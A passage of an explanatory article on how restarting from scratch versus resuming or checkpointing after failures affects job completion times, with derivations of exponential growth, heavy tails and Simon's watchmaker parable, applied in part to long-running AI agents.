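# Restarting from scratch versus resuming from a checkpoint: how long a task takes when failures interrupt it

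## Jobs, failures and the ways to recover from them

In reliability theory and queueing theory, the completion time of a job is the total working time until the job is done, including work lost to failures. A job that needs five hours on a machine that never fails may need six hours, or even sixty, on a machine that sometimes does. The difference depends largely on whether the job continues after a failure from the point of interruption, from a saved copy, or from the beginning.

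If a job restarts from scratch after every failure and failures occur at a constant rate, its average completion time grows exponentially with its length. Saving checkpoints at regular intervals makes the average roughly proportional to the length instead. If job lengths vary, restarting from scratch can also make the average completion time infinite. Mathematicians derived these results for computers and communication networks. The results also apply to AI agents, which may work for hours on one task, to the extent that agents fail the way machines or connections do.

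### A job and its completion time

Suppose someone copies a file from a distant computer. Over a connection that never breaks, the copy takes a time L, the job length. If the connection breaks before then, a simple transfer program discards the part that has arrived and the user has to begin again. Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues (2008), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over*, use this example, and also that of a telephone customer whose call drops and who has to explain everything afresh to a different employee. An attempt is one run from a starting point until success or failure. If N attempts fail, after times U₁, U₂ and so on, and the next one succeeds, the completion time is

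X = U₁ + U₂ + … + U_N + L.

The sum leaves out the time for repairs and reconnecting, which one can treat separately.

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands and editing files, and reading the results. The agent's harness is the software around the model, which passes on the instructions, executes the actions and stores the files. A trajectory is the full record of one run, action by action. In the third hour of a five-hour programming job, an agent might run a command that overwrites half of the repository, the project's store of code.

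Failure is harder to define for an agent than for a file copy. Agents make many small errors that they correct in the same run, and these only lengthen the work. In the models below, a failure is an event after which the attempt cannot reach a correct result without going back to an earlier state. Examples are the ruined repository, a crash of the harness, and a false assumption in hour three on which the agent builds everything that follows.

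The formula above fits false assumptions poorly because, unlike a broken connection, a false assumption doesn't end the attempt immediately. The attempt may run for the full five hours before a verifier (any check of whether the work is correct, such as a set of software tests) rejects the result. If the only check comes at the end, each failed attempt takes time L, and X = (N + 1)L.

### Hazard, half-life and renewal

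Let U be the time from the start of an attempt to the failure that would end it if the job were long enough. The survival function S(t) = P(U > t) is the chance that no failure has come by time t, so an attempt at a job of length L succeeds with probability S(L). The hazard λ(t) is the rate of failure at time t, given no failure so far: the chance of a failure in the next short stretch dt is about λ(t)dt. Either one determines the other, through

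S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds).

With a constant hazard λ this becomes S(t) = e^(−λt), the exponential distribution. An attempt that has already lasted four hours is then exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just begun. A constant hazard also has a half-life h, the job length at which one attempt succeeds half the time:

h = ln 2 / λ, and so S(L) = 2^(−L/h).

An agent with a half-life of five hours would finish a five-hour job on half of its attempts, a ten-hour job on a quarter, and a twenty-hour job on one in sixteen. The mean time to failure, 1/λ, is about 1.44 times the half-life.

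Most of the theory also assumes renewal, meaning that attempts are independent and statistically identical. The chance that the first n attempts all fail is then (1 − S(L))ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the job eventually finishes as long as S(L) is above zero, however small.

The renewal assumption can be false. In *Time Inhomogeneity in Longest Gap and Longest Run Problems*, Asmussen, Ivanovs and Nielsen (2015) studied a job of fixed length L that starts over after each failure, with a failure rate that changes with t, the total time since work began. The job is certain to finish if the rate stays a constant factor below (ln t)/L as t grows, but has a positive probability of never finishing if the rate stays a constant factor above it. Because the logarithm grows very slowly, even a modest, steady rise in the failure rate is enough to create this risk.

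### Mean and tail

The mean of the completion time, E[X], is its average over many jobs. The tail, P(X > x), is the chance that a job takes longer than x. The two can come apart badly. If 999 jobs in a thousand take one hour and the last takes 10,000 hours, the mean is about eleven hours, which describes none of them. One formula links mean and tail:

E[X] = ∫₀^∞ P(X > x) dx.

The mean is therefore finite only if the tail shrinks fast enough. Someone who must abandon a job at a deadline d may need only P(X > d), not the mean.

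When a tail falls exponentially, the chance of exceeding twenty hours is roughly the square of the chance of exceeding ten: if one job in a hundred takes more than ten hours, about one in ten thousand takes more than twenty. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, which in symbols reads

e^(εx) P(X > x) → ∞ for every ε > 0.

A power tail is a heavy tail of a particular shape,

P(X > x) ≈ c / x^α,

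where α is the tail index. With α = 1, doubling the time only halves the chance, so one job in two hundred would exceed twenty hours. Putting the power tail into the integral for the mean shows that the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. No single job takes forever in that case. But the average over a growing number of jobs never settles, because every so often one arrives that is long enough to drag it upwards again.

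For jobs that start over, the tail is also much harder to work out than the mean. In the lecture slides *Markov Renewal Methods in Restart Problems in Complex Systems* (2015), Asmussen labelled the mean "Easy" and the tail "Main problem here".

### Four ways to go on after a failure

Under RESUME, the job continues from where it stopped. Under RESTART, the same job starts over, with the same length L. Under REPLACE, a new job replaces the interrupted one, with a new length drawn from the same distribution. Queueing theorists call these preemptive resume, preemptive repeat identical and preemptive repeat different.

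Checkpointing lies between RESUME and RESTART. *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (2018) describes it as dividing a task into segments and, after a failure, returning to the last dividing point passed. Each dividing point is a checkpoint, a saved state from which work can continue. Checkpointing therefore applies RESTART within each segment, so a failure can destroy only the work done in the current segment. With a single segment, checkpointing is the same as plain RESTART. If saving takes no time, checkpointing approaches RESUME as the segments get shorter.

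Kulkarni, Nicola and Trivedi (1986), in *On Modeling the Performance and Reliability of Multi-Mode Computer Systems*, treat the rules together by tracking W(t), the useful work a machine has accumulated by time t. W(t) rises while the machine works. At a failure it keeps its value under RESUME and drops to zero under RESTART and REPLACE. One can extend this to checkpoints, where W(t) falls to the last saved level at a failure. The completion time is the first moment at which W(t) reaches the length of the job.

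In this example, a job needs five hours of work, and failures occur 3, 7 and 13 hours after work begins. The job saves a checkpoint after every two hours of useful work, and saving a checkpoint or returning to one takes no time.

| Rule | Course of the work | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| RESUME | The failure at hour 3 destroys nothing; the remaining two hours follow | 5 hours |
| Checkpointing | The failure at hour 3 destroys one hour; work goes on from the two-hour checkpoint | 6 hours |
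| REPLACE | The failure at hour 3 destroys three hours; the new job happens to need three and a half | 6.5 hours |
| RESTART | The failures at hours 3 and 7 destroy three hours and four hours; the third attempt succeeds | 12 hours |

REPLACE looks reasonably good in the table, but it leaves the original five-hour job unfinished. The rule suits a machine with a queue of interchangeable jobs, or an agent that can drop one software bug from a long list and pick up another, but it doesn't help a person waiting for a particular file.

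Some recovery rules are also unavailable after certain failures. A broken download leaves the partial file intact, so a program that keeps it can resume from there. Jelenković and Tan (2007), in *Characterizing Heavy-Tailed Distributions Induced by Retransmissions*, noted that download software already did this for large files, and argued that small files need it too on connections that fail often. The agent's ruined repository is a worse case because the failure has destroyed the state from which work would resume, leaving only an earlier copy, if the harness kept one. If the harness saved that copy after a false assumption had crept in, the copy contains the mistake too.

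RESTART and REPLACE are identical when all jobs have the same length, as Kulkarni and colleagues point out, but they differ when lengths vary. Suppose half of all jobs take one hour, half take ten, and the half-life is one hour. An attempt at a one-hour job succeeds half the time, while an attempt at a ten-hour job succeeds once in 1,024 times. Under REPLACE, a failed job is replaced by a new one drawn at random, which is equally likely to be short or long, so about one attempt in four succeeds. Under RESTART, the same job is retried until it finishes, so each ten-hour job needs 1,024 attempts on average.

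### Why RESTART was the hard case

Baykal-Gürsoy, Figueroa-Candia and Duan trace RESUME, REPLACE and RESTART to a 1962 paper by D. P. Gaver on waiting lines with interrupted service (*Completion times of jobs on two-state service processes and their asymptotic behavior*, 2025). *Preemptive Priority Queues*, an early article in *Operations Research*, applies the same rules to a counter where urgent customers interrupt the others. In 1980, Castillo and Siewiorek modelled a computer with two kinds of failure, one after which work could resume and one after which it had to be repeated.

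Kulkarni, Nicola and Trivedi, who often get the credit for the classification, applied it more broadly. Their 1986 paper covered machines that switch between several modes, each with its own working speed, and treated one rule at a time. Their 1984 technical report, *A Unified Model for Performance and Reliability of Fault-Tolerant/Multi-Mode Systems*, let a single machine combine two of the rules, and *The completion time of a job on multimode systems* (1987) extended the theory to a wider class of machines.

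Their tool was the Laplace transform φ(s) = E[e^(−sX)], a function that encodes the whole distribution of X. In the simplest case, with a constant hazard λ, a fixed job length L and no repair time, renewal gives an equation for it. Write q for e^(−(s+λ)L). Then

φ = q + (λ / (s + λ)) (1 − q) φ.

The term q covers an attempt that succeeds. The rest covers an attempt that fails at some time before L, after which the whole problem begins again, which is why φ stands on the right-hand side as well. Solving for φ gives

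φ = (s + λ) q / (s + λq).

If L varies from job to job, RESTART and REPLACE differ only in when we take the average. RESTART keeps the same L until the job is done, so we solve for φ first and then average it over L. REPLACE draws a new L for every attempt, so we average q before solving. If job lengths are exponential with mean 1/ν, the average of q is ν / (ν + s + λ), and the solution for REPLACE simplifies to φ = ν / (ν + s). This is the transform of the job length itself, so failures do not change the distribution of completion times. The solution for RESTART does not simplify this way, because q is in the denominator when we average, and the result is not a ratio of polynomials.

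That matters because the standard method can handle ratios of polynomials. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Many job lengths can be described as the time a finite Markov chain takes to reach its final state. Such times have what are called phase-type distributions. An example is the length of a job made of several stages, each with an exponential length. If failures arrive at a constant rate, completion times under RESUME are also phase-type, because a failure leaves the chain in its current stage. The same is true under REPLACE, because a failure sends the chain back to a newly drawn first stage. Matrix algebra then gives the whole distribution of completion times, and its tail always falls exponentially.

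Bobbio and Trivedi (1990) state this closure for "any mixture of preemptive policies" in *Computation of the distribution of the completion time when the work requirement…*. Asmussen and colleagues apply it only to RESUME and REPLACE. It cannot cover RESTART, because the chain would need a separate state for every possible length of the interrupted job, which is impossible in a finite chain.

For RESTART, researchers could write down a transform of the completion time distribution but could not invert it by hand. Chimento and Trivedi (1993), in *The Completion Time of Programs on Processors Subject to Failure and Repair*, devised a numerical procedure for computing the distribution. According to Asmussen and colleagues, it gave results for a few cases, up to completion times of about three times the mean job length, but seemed to become unstable beyond that, where the tail lies.

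Baykal-Gürsoy and colleagues credit Gaver with noticing in 1962 that the mean and variance of the completion time may not exist under RESTART. Jelenković and Tan credit Fiorini, Sheahan and Lipsky with first recognising, in 2005, that the cause is a power tail, and Sheahan, Lipsky, Fiorini and Asmussen with proving it rigorously in 2006. In 2008, Asmussen and colleagues proved the general theorem that RESTART produces a heavy tail whenever job lengths have no upper limit, whatever the distribution of the times between failures.

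## How long a job takes when every failure sends it back to the start

If a job under RESTART has a fixed length L and the hazard λ is constant, one can find its mean completion time by analyzing only the first attempt.

Write m for E[X], and suppose the first failure would come u hours after the start. If u is smaller than L, the job has lost u hours and begins again, with a mean of m hours still ahead of it. If u is larger than L, the job finishes after L hours. Averaging over u, which has the density λe^(−λu), gives

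m = ∫₀ᴸ (u + m) λe^(−λu) du + L e^(−λL).

The terms without m add up to the mean length of one attempt, (1 − e^(−λL))/λ. The remaining term is m times the chance that the attempt fails. So

m = (1 − e^(−λL))/λ + (1 − e^(−λL)) m,

and solving for m gives

E[X] = (e^(λL) − 1)/λ.

Counting failures gives the same mean completion time. An attempt succeeds with probability e^(−λL), so a job needs e^(λL) attempts on average, and all but the last fail. The mean number of failures is therefore e^(λL) − 1. Failures arrive at an average rate of λ per working hour, so the mean completion time is (e^(λL) − 1)/λ working hours.

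When the job is short compared with the half-life, the mean is close to L + λL²/2, so failures add little time. With a half-life of one hour, a six-minute job takes 3.5% longer on average than it would without failures. For longer jobs, adding one half-life to the job's length slightly more than doubles the mean. An eight-hour job takes an average of 368 hours, or about fifteen days, and a sixteen-hour job takes about 94,500 hours, or nearly eleven years.

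Because the growth is exponential, a modest improvement can save a great deal of time. Doubling the half-life to two hours cuts the mean time for the sixteen-hour job from eleven years to 736 hours. Doubling the machine's speed instead, with the half-life still at one hour, cuts it to 368 hours, because the job is then only eight hours long.

If every failure also adds a fixed delay r for repairs or reconnecting, the mean completion time grows by r(e^(λL) − 1). The eight-hour job fails 255 times on average, so a delay of ten minutes per failure would add 42.5 hours to its mean.

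### When the hazard is not constant

The argument doesn't depend on the exponential distribution, only on renewal. Pal and Reuveni (2016), in *First Passage Under Restart*, give a general version for any process that starts afresh at random times. If the process would take a time T without interruption, and a restart comes after a time R, the mean is E[min(T, R)] / P(T < R). For a job of fixed length, T is L and R is the failure time U. The mean of min(L, U) is the area under the survival function up to L, so

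E[X] = ∫₀ᴸ S(t) dt / S(L).

The numerator is the mean length of an attempt, and 1/S(L) is the mean number of attempts. An attempt's mean length cannot exceed the mean time to failure. If the mean time to failure is finite, the expected completion time for long jobs therefore grows almost entirely because of 1/S(L), and it grows exponentially only if the survival function S falls exponentially.

Knowing the length at which half of all attempts succeed is not enough to predict the mean time for longer jobs, because the mean also depends on how the hazard changes as an attempt ages. For example, three machines might each have an even chance of getting through the first hour. The first has a constant hazard. The second has a hazard that falls with the age of the attempt, so that S(t) = 1/(1 + t), and the third has one that rises in proportion to the age, so that S(t) = 2^(−t²). A four-hour job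 takes an average of 21.6 hours on the first machine, 8 hours on the second, and about 70,000 hours on the third. A sixteen-hour job takes an average of only 48 hours on the second machine.

### Jobs made of steps

Many jobs consist of steps, each of which either works or fails. If there are n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the mean number of steps performed, failed ones included, is

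(p^(−n) − 1)/(1 − p).

Wang and Lu (2026) derive the formula above as a special case in *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe*. In their model, each step has probability q of a catastrophe that destroys all progress, and the mean completion time is (1 − P)/(qP), where P is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Setting P = pⁿ and q = 1 − p gives the formula.

Toueg and Babaoğlu, in *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem*, written in 1983, allowed the steps to differ in length and reliability. Let step k take a time t_k and succeed with probability p_k, and let M_k be the mean time to get through the first k steps. Leaving out any cost of restarting, their recurrence is

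M_k = (M_(k−1) + t_k) / p_k.

To pass step k, the job has to get through the earlier steps and then try step k. It goes through this sequence 1/p_k times on average. Solving the recurrence shows that step k adds t_k divided by p_k p_(k+1) … p_n to the mean time, where the divisor is the chance of succeeding at step k and all the later steps.

When every failure sends a job back to the start, the order of its steps affects how long it takes. Suppose a job has ten one-hour steps, nine of which always work and one of which works half the time. Each attempt at the job has a one-half chance of succeeding, whatever the order. If the unreliable step comes first, the job takes 11 hours on average, because only that step has to be repeated after a failure. If it comes last, all ten steps have to be repeated, and the average is 20 hours.

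### Errors that come to light late

In the cases so far, a failure ends the attempt immediately or at the end of the current step. If failures are detected only at the end of an attempt, even a failed attempt takes the full time, and the job takes n·p^(−n) steps on average, or L e^(λL) in continuous time. *Energy-aware checkpointing of divisible tasks with soft or hard deadlines* (2013) derives the continuous formula for a program that checks for errors at the end of each run and repeats the run until it finds none.

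Toueg and Babaoğlu's recurrence covers the cases in between, where a verifier runs at intervals but the work isn't saved. The table compares all three for a half-life of one hour.

| Job length (hours) | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Mean if failures show at once | Mean with a check every hour | Mean with one check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 4.3 | 6 | 8 |
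| 4 | 1 in 16 | 21.6 | 30 | 64 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 368 | 510 | 2,048 |
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 94,500 | 131,000 | 1,050,000 |

For the eight-hour job, hourly checks cut the mean time to a quarter of what it is with a single check at the end. A failed check still sends the job back to the beginning, so hourly checks save time only by ending failed attempts sooner. More frequent checks would bring the mean closer to 368 hours, but never below it. For long jobs, checking only at the end multiplies the mean by about λL compared with detecting failures immediately. That factor is 11 for the sixteen-hour job, which is large but has much less effect than the exponential growth with job length in all three columns.

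### Simon's watchmakers

The best-known example of this arithmetic is a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity*, by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962). Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces, and he loses his shop as a result. Hora prospers because he builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

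Simon supposed a 1% chance that the telephone rings while either man is adding a part. The formula for steps, with p = 0.99 and n = 1,000, gives Tempus a mean of 2,316,257 steps per watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten pieces each (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch). Each assembly takes 10.57 steps on average, so a watch takes him about 1,174 steps. Hora is therefore about 1,970 times faster.

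Simon's own figure was about 4,000, which he got by multiplying three ratios. Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts as Hora per completed assembly, and loses about 20 times as many parts at each interruption (100 against five). But Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for every one of Tempus's. Multiplying 20,000 by 20 and dividing by 111 gives about 3,600, which Simon rounded up.

*Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996), a set of notes for an MIT computer systems course, credits Nancy Lynch with pointing out that the calculation is wrong and Tom Leighton with the correct analysis. The error is in the factor of 20, which is accurate for interrupted attempts but ignores the time Hora spends on the nine in ten attempts that are not interrupted. Averaged over all attempts, Tempus adds about 100 parts per attempt and Hora about 9.6. Replacing 20 with the ratio of these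 averages, about 10.5, roughly halves Simon's answer and brings it into line with the exact formula.

The error hardly affects Simon's argument, which depends much more on his choice of a 1% chance of interruption per part. If the chance is 0.1%, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,116, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast. With no interruptions, Tempus would be faster, needing 1,000 steps to Hora's 1,110. The ratio is enormous at 1% because interruptions then come every 100 parts on average, and a watch has 1,000 parts.

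Simon used the parable to argue that complex organisms could evolve quickly if there were stable intermediate forms. In 1955, H. Jacobson had estimated how long evolution would take to reach a complex state without such forms, and the times were so long that reaching one looked improbable. On Simon's account, Jacobson had applied RESTART to a process that had checkpoints.

### How far completion times spread around the mean

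A mean of 368 hours for an eight-hour job does not imply that most such jobs take about 368 hours. The number of failed attempts N has a geometric distribution,

P(N = k) = (1 − S(L))ᵏ S(L),

and this distribution is very spread out when S(L) is small. Its most likely single value is always zero, however long the job, since each further failure makes the outcome a little less probable.

When a job takes hundreds of attempts, the lengths of the failed ones average out, so nearly all the uncertainty in the total time X comes from the number of attempts. That number has a geometric distribution, which is close to exponential when its mean is large. X divided by its mean therefore approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1 as the job gets longer. Asmussen and colleagues derived this limit in 2008 for any distribution of failure times with a finite mean, so it doesn't require a constant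 hazard.

The exponential distribution has a median of 0.69 times its mean, and its 95th percentile is three times its mean. For constant hazard the standard deviation of X also has a simple form,

√(e^(2λL) − 2λL e^(λL) − 1) / λ,

which approaches the mean as L grows. With the half-life again at one hour:

| Job length (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | 95th percentile | 95th percentile divided by mean |
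|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 21.6 | 18.6 | 58.8 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 368 | 361 | 1,090 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 94,500 | 94,500 | 283,000 | 3.0 |

Short jobs are more predictable relative to their mean because many of them finish at the first attempt, in exactly L hours.

For jobs made of steps, Wang and Lu measured the error of the exponential approximation as the largest gap between the exact and approximate cumulative distributions, and proved upper and lower bounds on it that match up to a constant factor. For a long job of n identical steps, the error is of the order of n(1 − p) times the chance that one attempt succeeds. The approximation therefore becomes very accurate when each attempt is very unlikely to succeed.

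The exponential distribution is memoryless and each failure sends the job back to the start, so failed attempts don't reduce the expected time remaining. If an eight-hour job has already taken 368 hours and has just failed again, the mean time remaining is 368 hours, the same as when it began.

The spread in completion times also lengthens the wait when several jobs must all finish. Asmussen and colleagues mention a computation divided among many processors, where a failure on one processor restarts only that processor's part, and the computation finishes when the slowest part does. If a hundred processors each have an eight-hour part, the slowest part takes about 1,900 hours on average, five times the mean for a single part.

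### The exact rate at which the tail falls

For a fixed job length, the chance of a very long completion time does fall exponentially in the end:

P(X > x) ≈ c e^(−γx) for large x.

The rate γ is the positive root of

∫₀ᴸ e^(γy) G(dy) = 1,

where G is the distribution of the failure time, so that G(dy) is the chance of a failure between y and y + dy. Mathematicians call γ the Cramér root, after a similar equation for the ruin of insurance companies.

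The equation for γ comes from the same step as the mean. For a job to need more than x hours, where x is large, the first attempt has to fail at some time y before L, and the restarted job then has to take more than x − y hours. If the tail has the form e^(−γx), then e^(−γx) must equal the integral of e^(−γ(x−y)) G(dy) from 0 to L. Dividing both sides by e^(−γx) gives the equation.

At γ = 0 the integral is just the chance that an attempt fails, 1 − S(L). So γ only has to be large enough to make up the missing S(L), and when S(L) is small a small γ will do. Replacing e^(γy) by 1 + γy turns the equation into

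γ ≈ S(L) / ∫₀ᴸ y G(dy),

and for long jobs the integral in the denominator approaches the mean time to failure, E[U]. Asmussen and colleagues prove that γ indeed shrinks like S(L)/E[U]. One can read this as a rate of success: new attempts begin about once every E[U] hours, and a fraction S(L) of them succeed.

With a constant hazard the equation reduces to

γe^(−γL) = λe^(−λL), with γ different from λ unless λL = 1.

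The function ye^(−yL) rises until y = 1/L and then falls, so it takes the same value at two points, one on either side of 1/L. These points are the hazard λ and the tail's decay rate γ. If the job length equals the half-life, γ is exactly 2λ, and the tail falls by a factor of four for each half-life of extra time. If the job is two half-lives long, γ is λ/2. At eight half-lives, γ is about λ/250, close to the approximate value of λ/256.

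The formula is useful well before x becomes large. Let D be the time lost to failures, X − L. Asmussen and colleagues bound its tail on both sides:

e^(−γL) e^(−γx) ≤ P(D > x) ≤ e^(−γx).

For the eight-hour job with a half-life of one hour, e^(−γL) is 0.978, so the exponential e^(−γx) is accurate to within about 2% for every x.

If an attempt has some chance of surviving for a fixed length L, γ is positive, so the completion time of a job of that length never has a heavy tail under renewal. But γ falls towards zero as L grows, so a collection of jobs with no upper limit on their lengths has no positive lower bound on γ to limit the tail of its completion times.

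### Failure rates that change over calendar time

The hazard in the formulas above depends on how long the current attempt has lasted. The failure rate can instead depend on clock time, as when a network is busiest at certain hours or a machine wears out. The renewal argument then no longer holds, because a new attempt may not face the same risk of failure as the previous one.

Let r(t) be the failure rate t hours after work began. The threshold (ln t)/L, above which a job may never finish, comes from counting successes. An attempt that begins at a late time t succeeds with a chance of about e^(−L r(t)), and new attempts begin at the rate r(t). Over all future time, the expected number of attempts long enough to finish the job is therefore about

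∫ r(t) e^(−L r(t)) dt.

If r(t) = c(ln t)/L, the exponential factor is t^(−c), and the integral is infinite when c is at most 1. Asmussen and colleagues proved in their 2015 paper on changing failure rates that the job is certain to finish whenever the integral is infinite. When c is greater than 1, the integral is finite, and successful attempts become rare so quickly that there may never be one.

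For an eight-hour job, the threshold is 0.86 failures per hour after 1,000 hours and reaches twice that after a million hours. The threshold matters only if the failure rate keeps rising forever. If the rate stopped rising at its million-hour level, the job would again be certain to finish, but it would take about 580,000 more hours on average. For work with any realistic deadline, the size of the failure rate matters much more than whether it eventually crosses the threshold.

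Close to the threshold, a job can be certain to finish yet have an infinite mean completion time. Asmussen and colleagues considered a one-hour job with failure rate ln t + b ln ln t. If b is below 1, the mean and all higher moments are finite. If b is between 1 and 2, the job is still certain to finish, but the mean is infinite. Rates further below the threshold give a finite mean but can still produce a heavy tail, even when the job's length is fixed. For a job of length L, if r(t) = b ln t and bL is below 1, the logarithm of P(D > t) falls like −t^(1−bL) ln t, which is slower than the −γt of a constant failure rate.

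Falling rates thin the tail. A job that is still unfinished after t hours must have met a failure in every stretch of L hours, and there are about t/L separate stretches. If the rate falls like a/t^b, the chance of a failure in each stretch shrinks as time passes, and multiplying these chances gives a tail of roughly

e^(−(b/L) t ln t).

This tail falls faster than any exponential. The constant a does not appear at this level of precision, so in the far tail, how fast the failure rate falls matters more than where it started. If the rate falls exponentially, like ae^(−bt), the tail is thinner still, roughly e^(−bt²/(2L)). But if the rate stops falling and settles at some positive level, the tail is again exponential, with the root γ for that level.

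Changes in working speed have the same effect as changes in the failure rate. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour and the machine works at speed v(t), the failure rate per unit of work is λ/v(t). For finishing the job, a machine that gradually slows down is therefore equivalent to one that fails more and more often. Asmussen and colleagues extend their results to changing speeds by measuring time in units of work done.

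## Why varying job lengths give completion times a power-law tail

When all jobs have the same length, the tail of the completion time falls exponentially at a rate γ, which shrinks quickly as the length grows. But job lengths usually vary. A file server, for example, sends both short pages and long films. So suppose that the job length L is random and that every job runs under RESTART. Very long jobs may be rare, but they take so much time to complete that they can determine the tail of the completion time and even make its mean infinite.

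### How two exponentials make a power law

Let failures have a constant hazard λ, and let job lengths be exponential with rate λ_F, so that the mean length is 1/λ_F. For a job of length t, the approximation γ ≈ S(t)/E[U] gives λe^(−λt). We use this rate for a single job, average over the lengths, and then write s for e^(−λt):

P(X > x | L = t) ≈ exp(−λx e^(−λt))

P(X > x) ≈ ∫₀^∞ exp(−λx e^(−λt)) λ_F e^(−λ_F t) dt

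= ∫₀¹ α s^(α−1) e^(−λxs) ds

≈ Γ(1 + α) / (λx)^α.

The tail index α is λ_F/λ, the mean time between failures divided by the mean job length. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Γ(1 + α) is 1 for α = 1 and 2 for α = 2. The last step changes the upper limit of the integral from 1 to infinity, which makes almost no difference once x is many times the mean time between failures.

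The power law also follows from a rougher argument. A long job of length t takes about e^(λt)/λ hours on average, so a job that takes x hours typically has a length of about ln(λx)/λ. The chance that a job is at least that long is e^(−λ_F ln(λx)/λ), which equals (λx)^(−α). This is a power of x because the chance of a long job falls exponentially with its length, while the average time to complete it grows exponentially. The factor Γ(1 + α) accounts for random variation in completion times, since some shorter jobs take more than x hours and some longer ones take less.

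The mean follows from averaging (e^(λL) − 1)/λ over the lengths. If λ_F is greater than λ,

E[X] = 1/(λ_F − λ),

and otherwise the mean is infinite. Suppose the mean job length is one hour and failures come every 1.5 hours on average. Then α is 1.5 and the mean completion time is three hours, which looks harmless. But about one job in 410 takes more than 100 hours, and about one in 13,000 takes more than 1,000. The jobs that take more than 100 hours use about a quarter of all working time.

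The variance in this example is infinite. For a job of length L, the mean of X² grows like e^(2λL), and its average over all jobs is finite only if λ_F is greater than 2λ. A finite variance therefore requires the mean time between failures to be more than twice the mean job length. In general, the mean of X^m is finite only if m is less than α.

The jobs responsible for the tail are not extraordinarily long. *Importance Sampling for Failure Recovery Probabilities in Computing and Data Transmission* (Asmussen, 2008), a set of lecture slides, derives the length of a job given that its completion time exceeds x. For large x, the length is ln(λx)/λ plus a random amount whose distribution does not depend on x. In the example, jobs that take more than 100 hours to complete average about six hours in length, and those that take more than 1,000 hours average just under ten. The lengths of the waiting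 jobs would therefore give little warning of such delays.

### Infinite means

If the mean job length and the mean time between failures are both one hour, the tail exponent α is 1 and about one job in 1,000 takes more than 1,000 hours. The average completion time over n jobs is typically around ln n hours plus a constant, so each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 hours to the average. If failures come twice as often, α is 1/2 and the average grows roughly in proportion to n.

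*Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* measures the share of time spent on useful work, which is the total length of the jobs divided by the total time they take, as the number of jobs goes to infinity. With exponential job lengths, this share approaches 1 − 1/α if α is greater than 1, and zero otherwise. In the three-hour example, it approaches a third. When the mean job length equals the mean time between failures, the share shrinks towards zero, although the machine completes every job. The share has a limit even if job lengths depend on one another, as when long jobs tend to arrive together, provided that the pattern of lengths doesn't change over time and failures are independent of the lengths.

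For other distributions, the mean completion time is the average over job lengths L of the mean for a fixed length, ∫₀ᴸ S(t) dt / S(L). If L and U have finite means, it is finite exactly when the average of 1/S(L) is finite. The same paper proves two simpler tests. The mean is infinite if, for every t beyond some length, a job is at least as likely to exceed t as an attempt is to survive to t. It is finite if, for some ε below 1, S(t) is at least P(L > t)^ε for all large t.

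Even on a reliable machine, the mean completion time can be infinite. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate, once every ten hours on average, and a job's length exceeds t hours with probability 1/t² for t above 1. The mean job length is two hours, but about one job in 14,000 takes more than a million hours to complete, and the mean completion time is infinite. Making failures a hundred times rarer would make such long completion times less common, but the mean would stay infinite, because e^(λL), where λ is the failure rate and L is the job length, has an infinite average for every positive λ.

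### Batches of jobs

*Instability of Sharing Systems in the Presence of Retransmissions* (2014) proves that when a server handles m jobs one at a time, their total time has a power-law tail with the same index as the time for a single job. The total is at least as long as the time for any one job, so its tail cannot be lighter. To show that the tail is not heavier either, the proof compares the server with a slower one that stays idle after each job until the next failure.

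The tail is more visible when jobs run in parallel and the batch must wait for the slowest. With α = 1.5 and a mean of three hours per job, a batch of 100 jobs has an even chance of taking more than 50 hours, and a batch of 1,000 more than 230. The time for the slowest job grows as the number of jobs to the power 1/α. If all jobs were the same length, it would grow only as the logarithm of that number.

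### Any lengths without an upper limit

The exponential distribution makes the calculation easy, but the heavy tail does not depend on it. The 2008 theorem by Asmussen and colleagues assumes only that job lengths have no upper limit. For any positive rate ε, there is a length t₀ beyond which γ is below ε, because γ falls towards zero as jobs get longer. Some fraction of jobs are longer than t₀, and the tail of their completion times falls more slowly than e^(−εx). The tail for all jobs together therefore also falls more slowly than e^(−εx), for every positive ε.

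How heavy the tail is depends on how the tail of the lengths compares with the tail of the failure times. Longer jobs make the tail of X heavier, and longer intervals between failures make it lighter. If the two distributions satisfy P(L > t) = S(t)^α, then

P(X > x) ≈ Γ(1 + α) (E[U]/x)^α.

The shape of S affects this formula only through the mean time to failure, E[U]. Two distributions that fall very fast and two that fall very slowly give the same tail index if the same power α links them. For exponential lengths and a constant hazard, the formula reduces to the one above. (A corollary in the 2008 preprint adds a logarithmic factor in that case, but it is a misprint: neither the paper's main theorem nor Asmussen's slides have one.)

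The mean job length alone does not determine α, because the tail depends on the longest jobs. Suppose each one-hour job in the earlier example consists of two stages, each exponential with a mean of half an hour. The mean length is still one hour and failures come every 1.5 hours, but the tail of the length distribution decays at a rate of two per hour instead of one, so α doubles to 3. The mean completion time drops from three hours to just under two, the variance becomes finite, and only about one job in 5,000 takes more than 100 hours. Asmussen's formula for such lengths contains a factor of ln x, which makes the tail slightly heavier than a pure power. According to Asmussen and colleagues, their formula for this family of lengths fits earlier numerical results with a constant hazard very well.

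### Four combinations of tails

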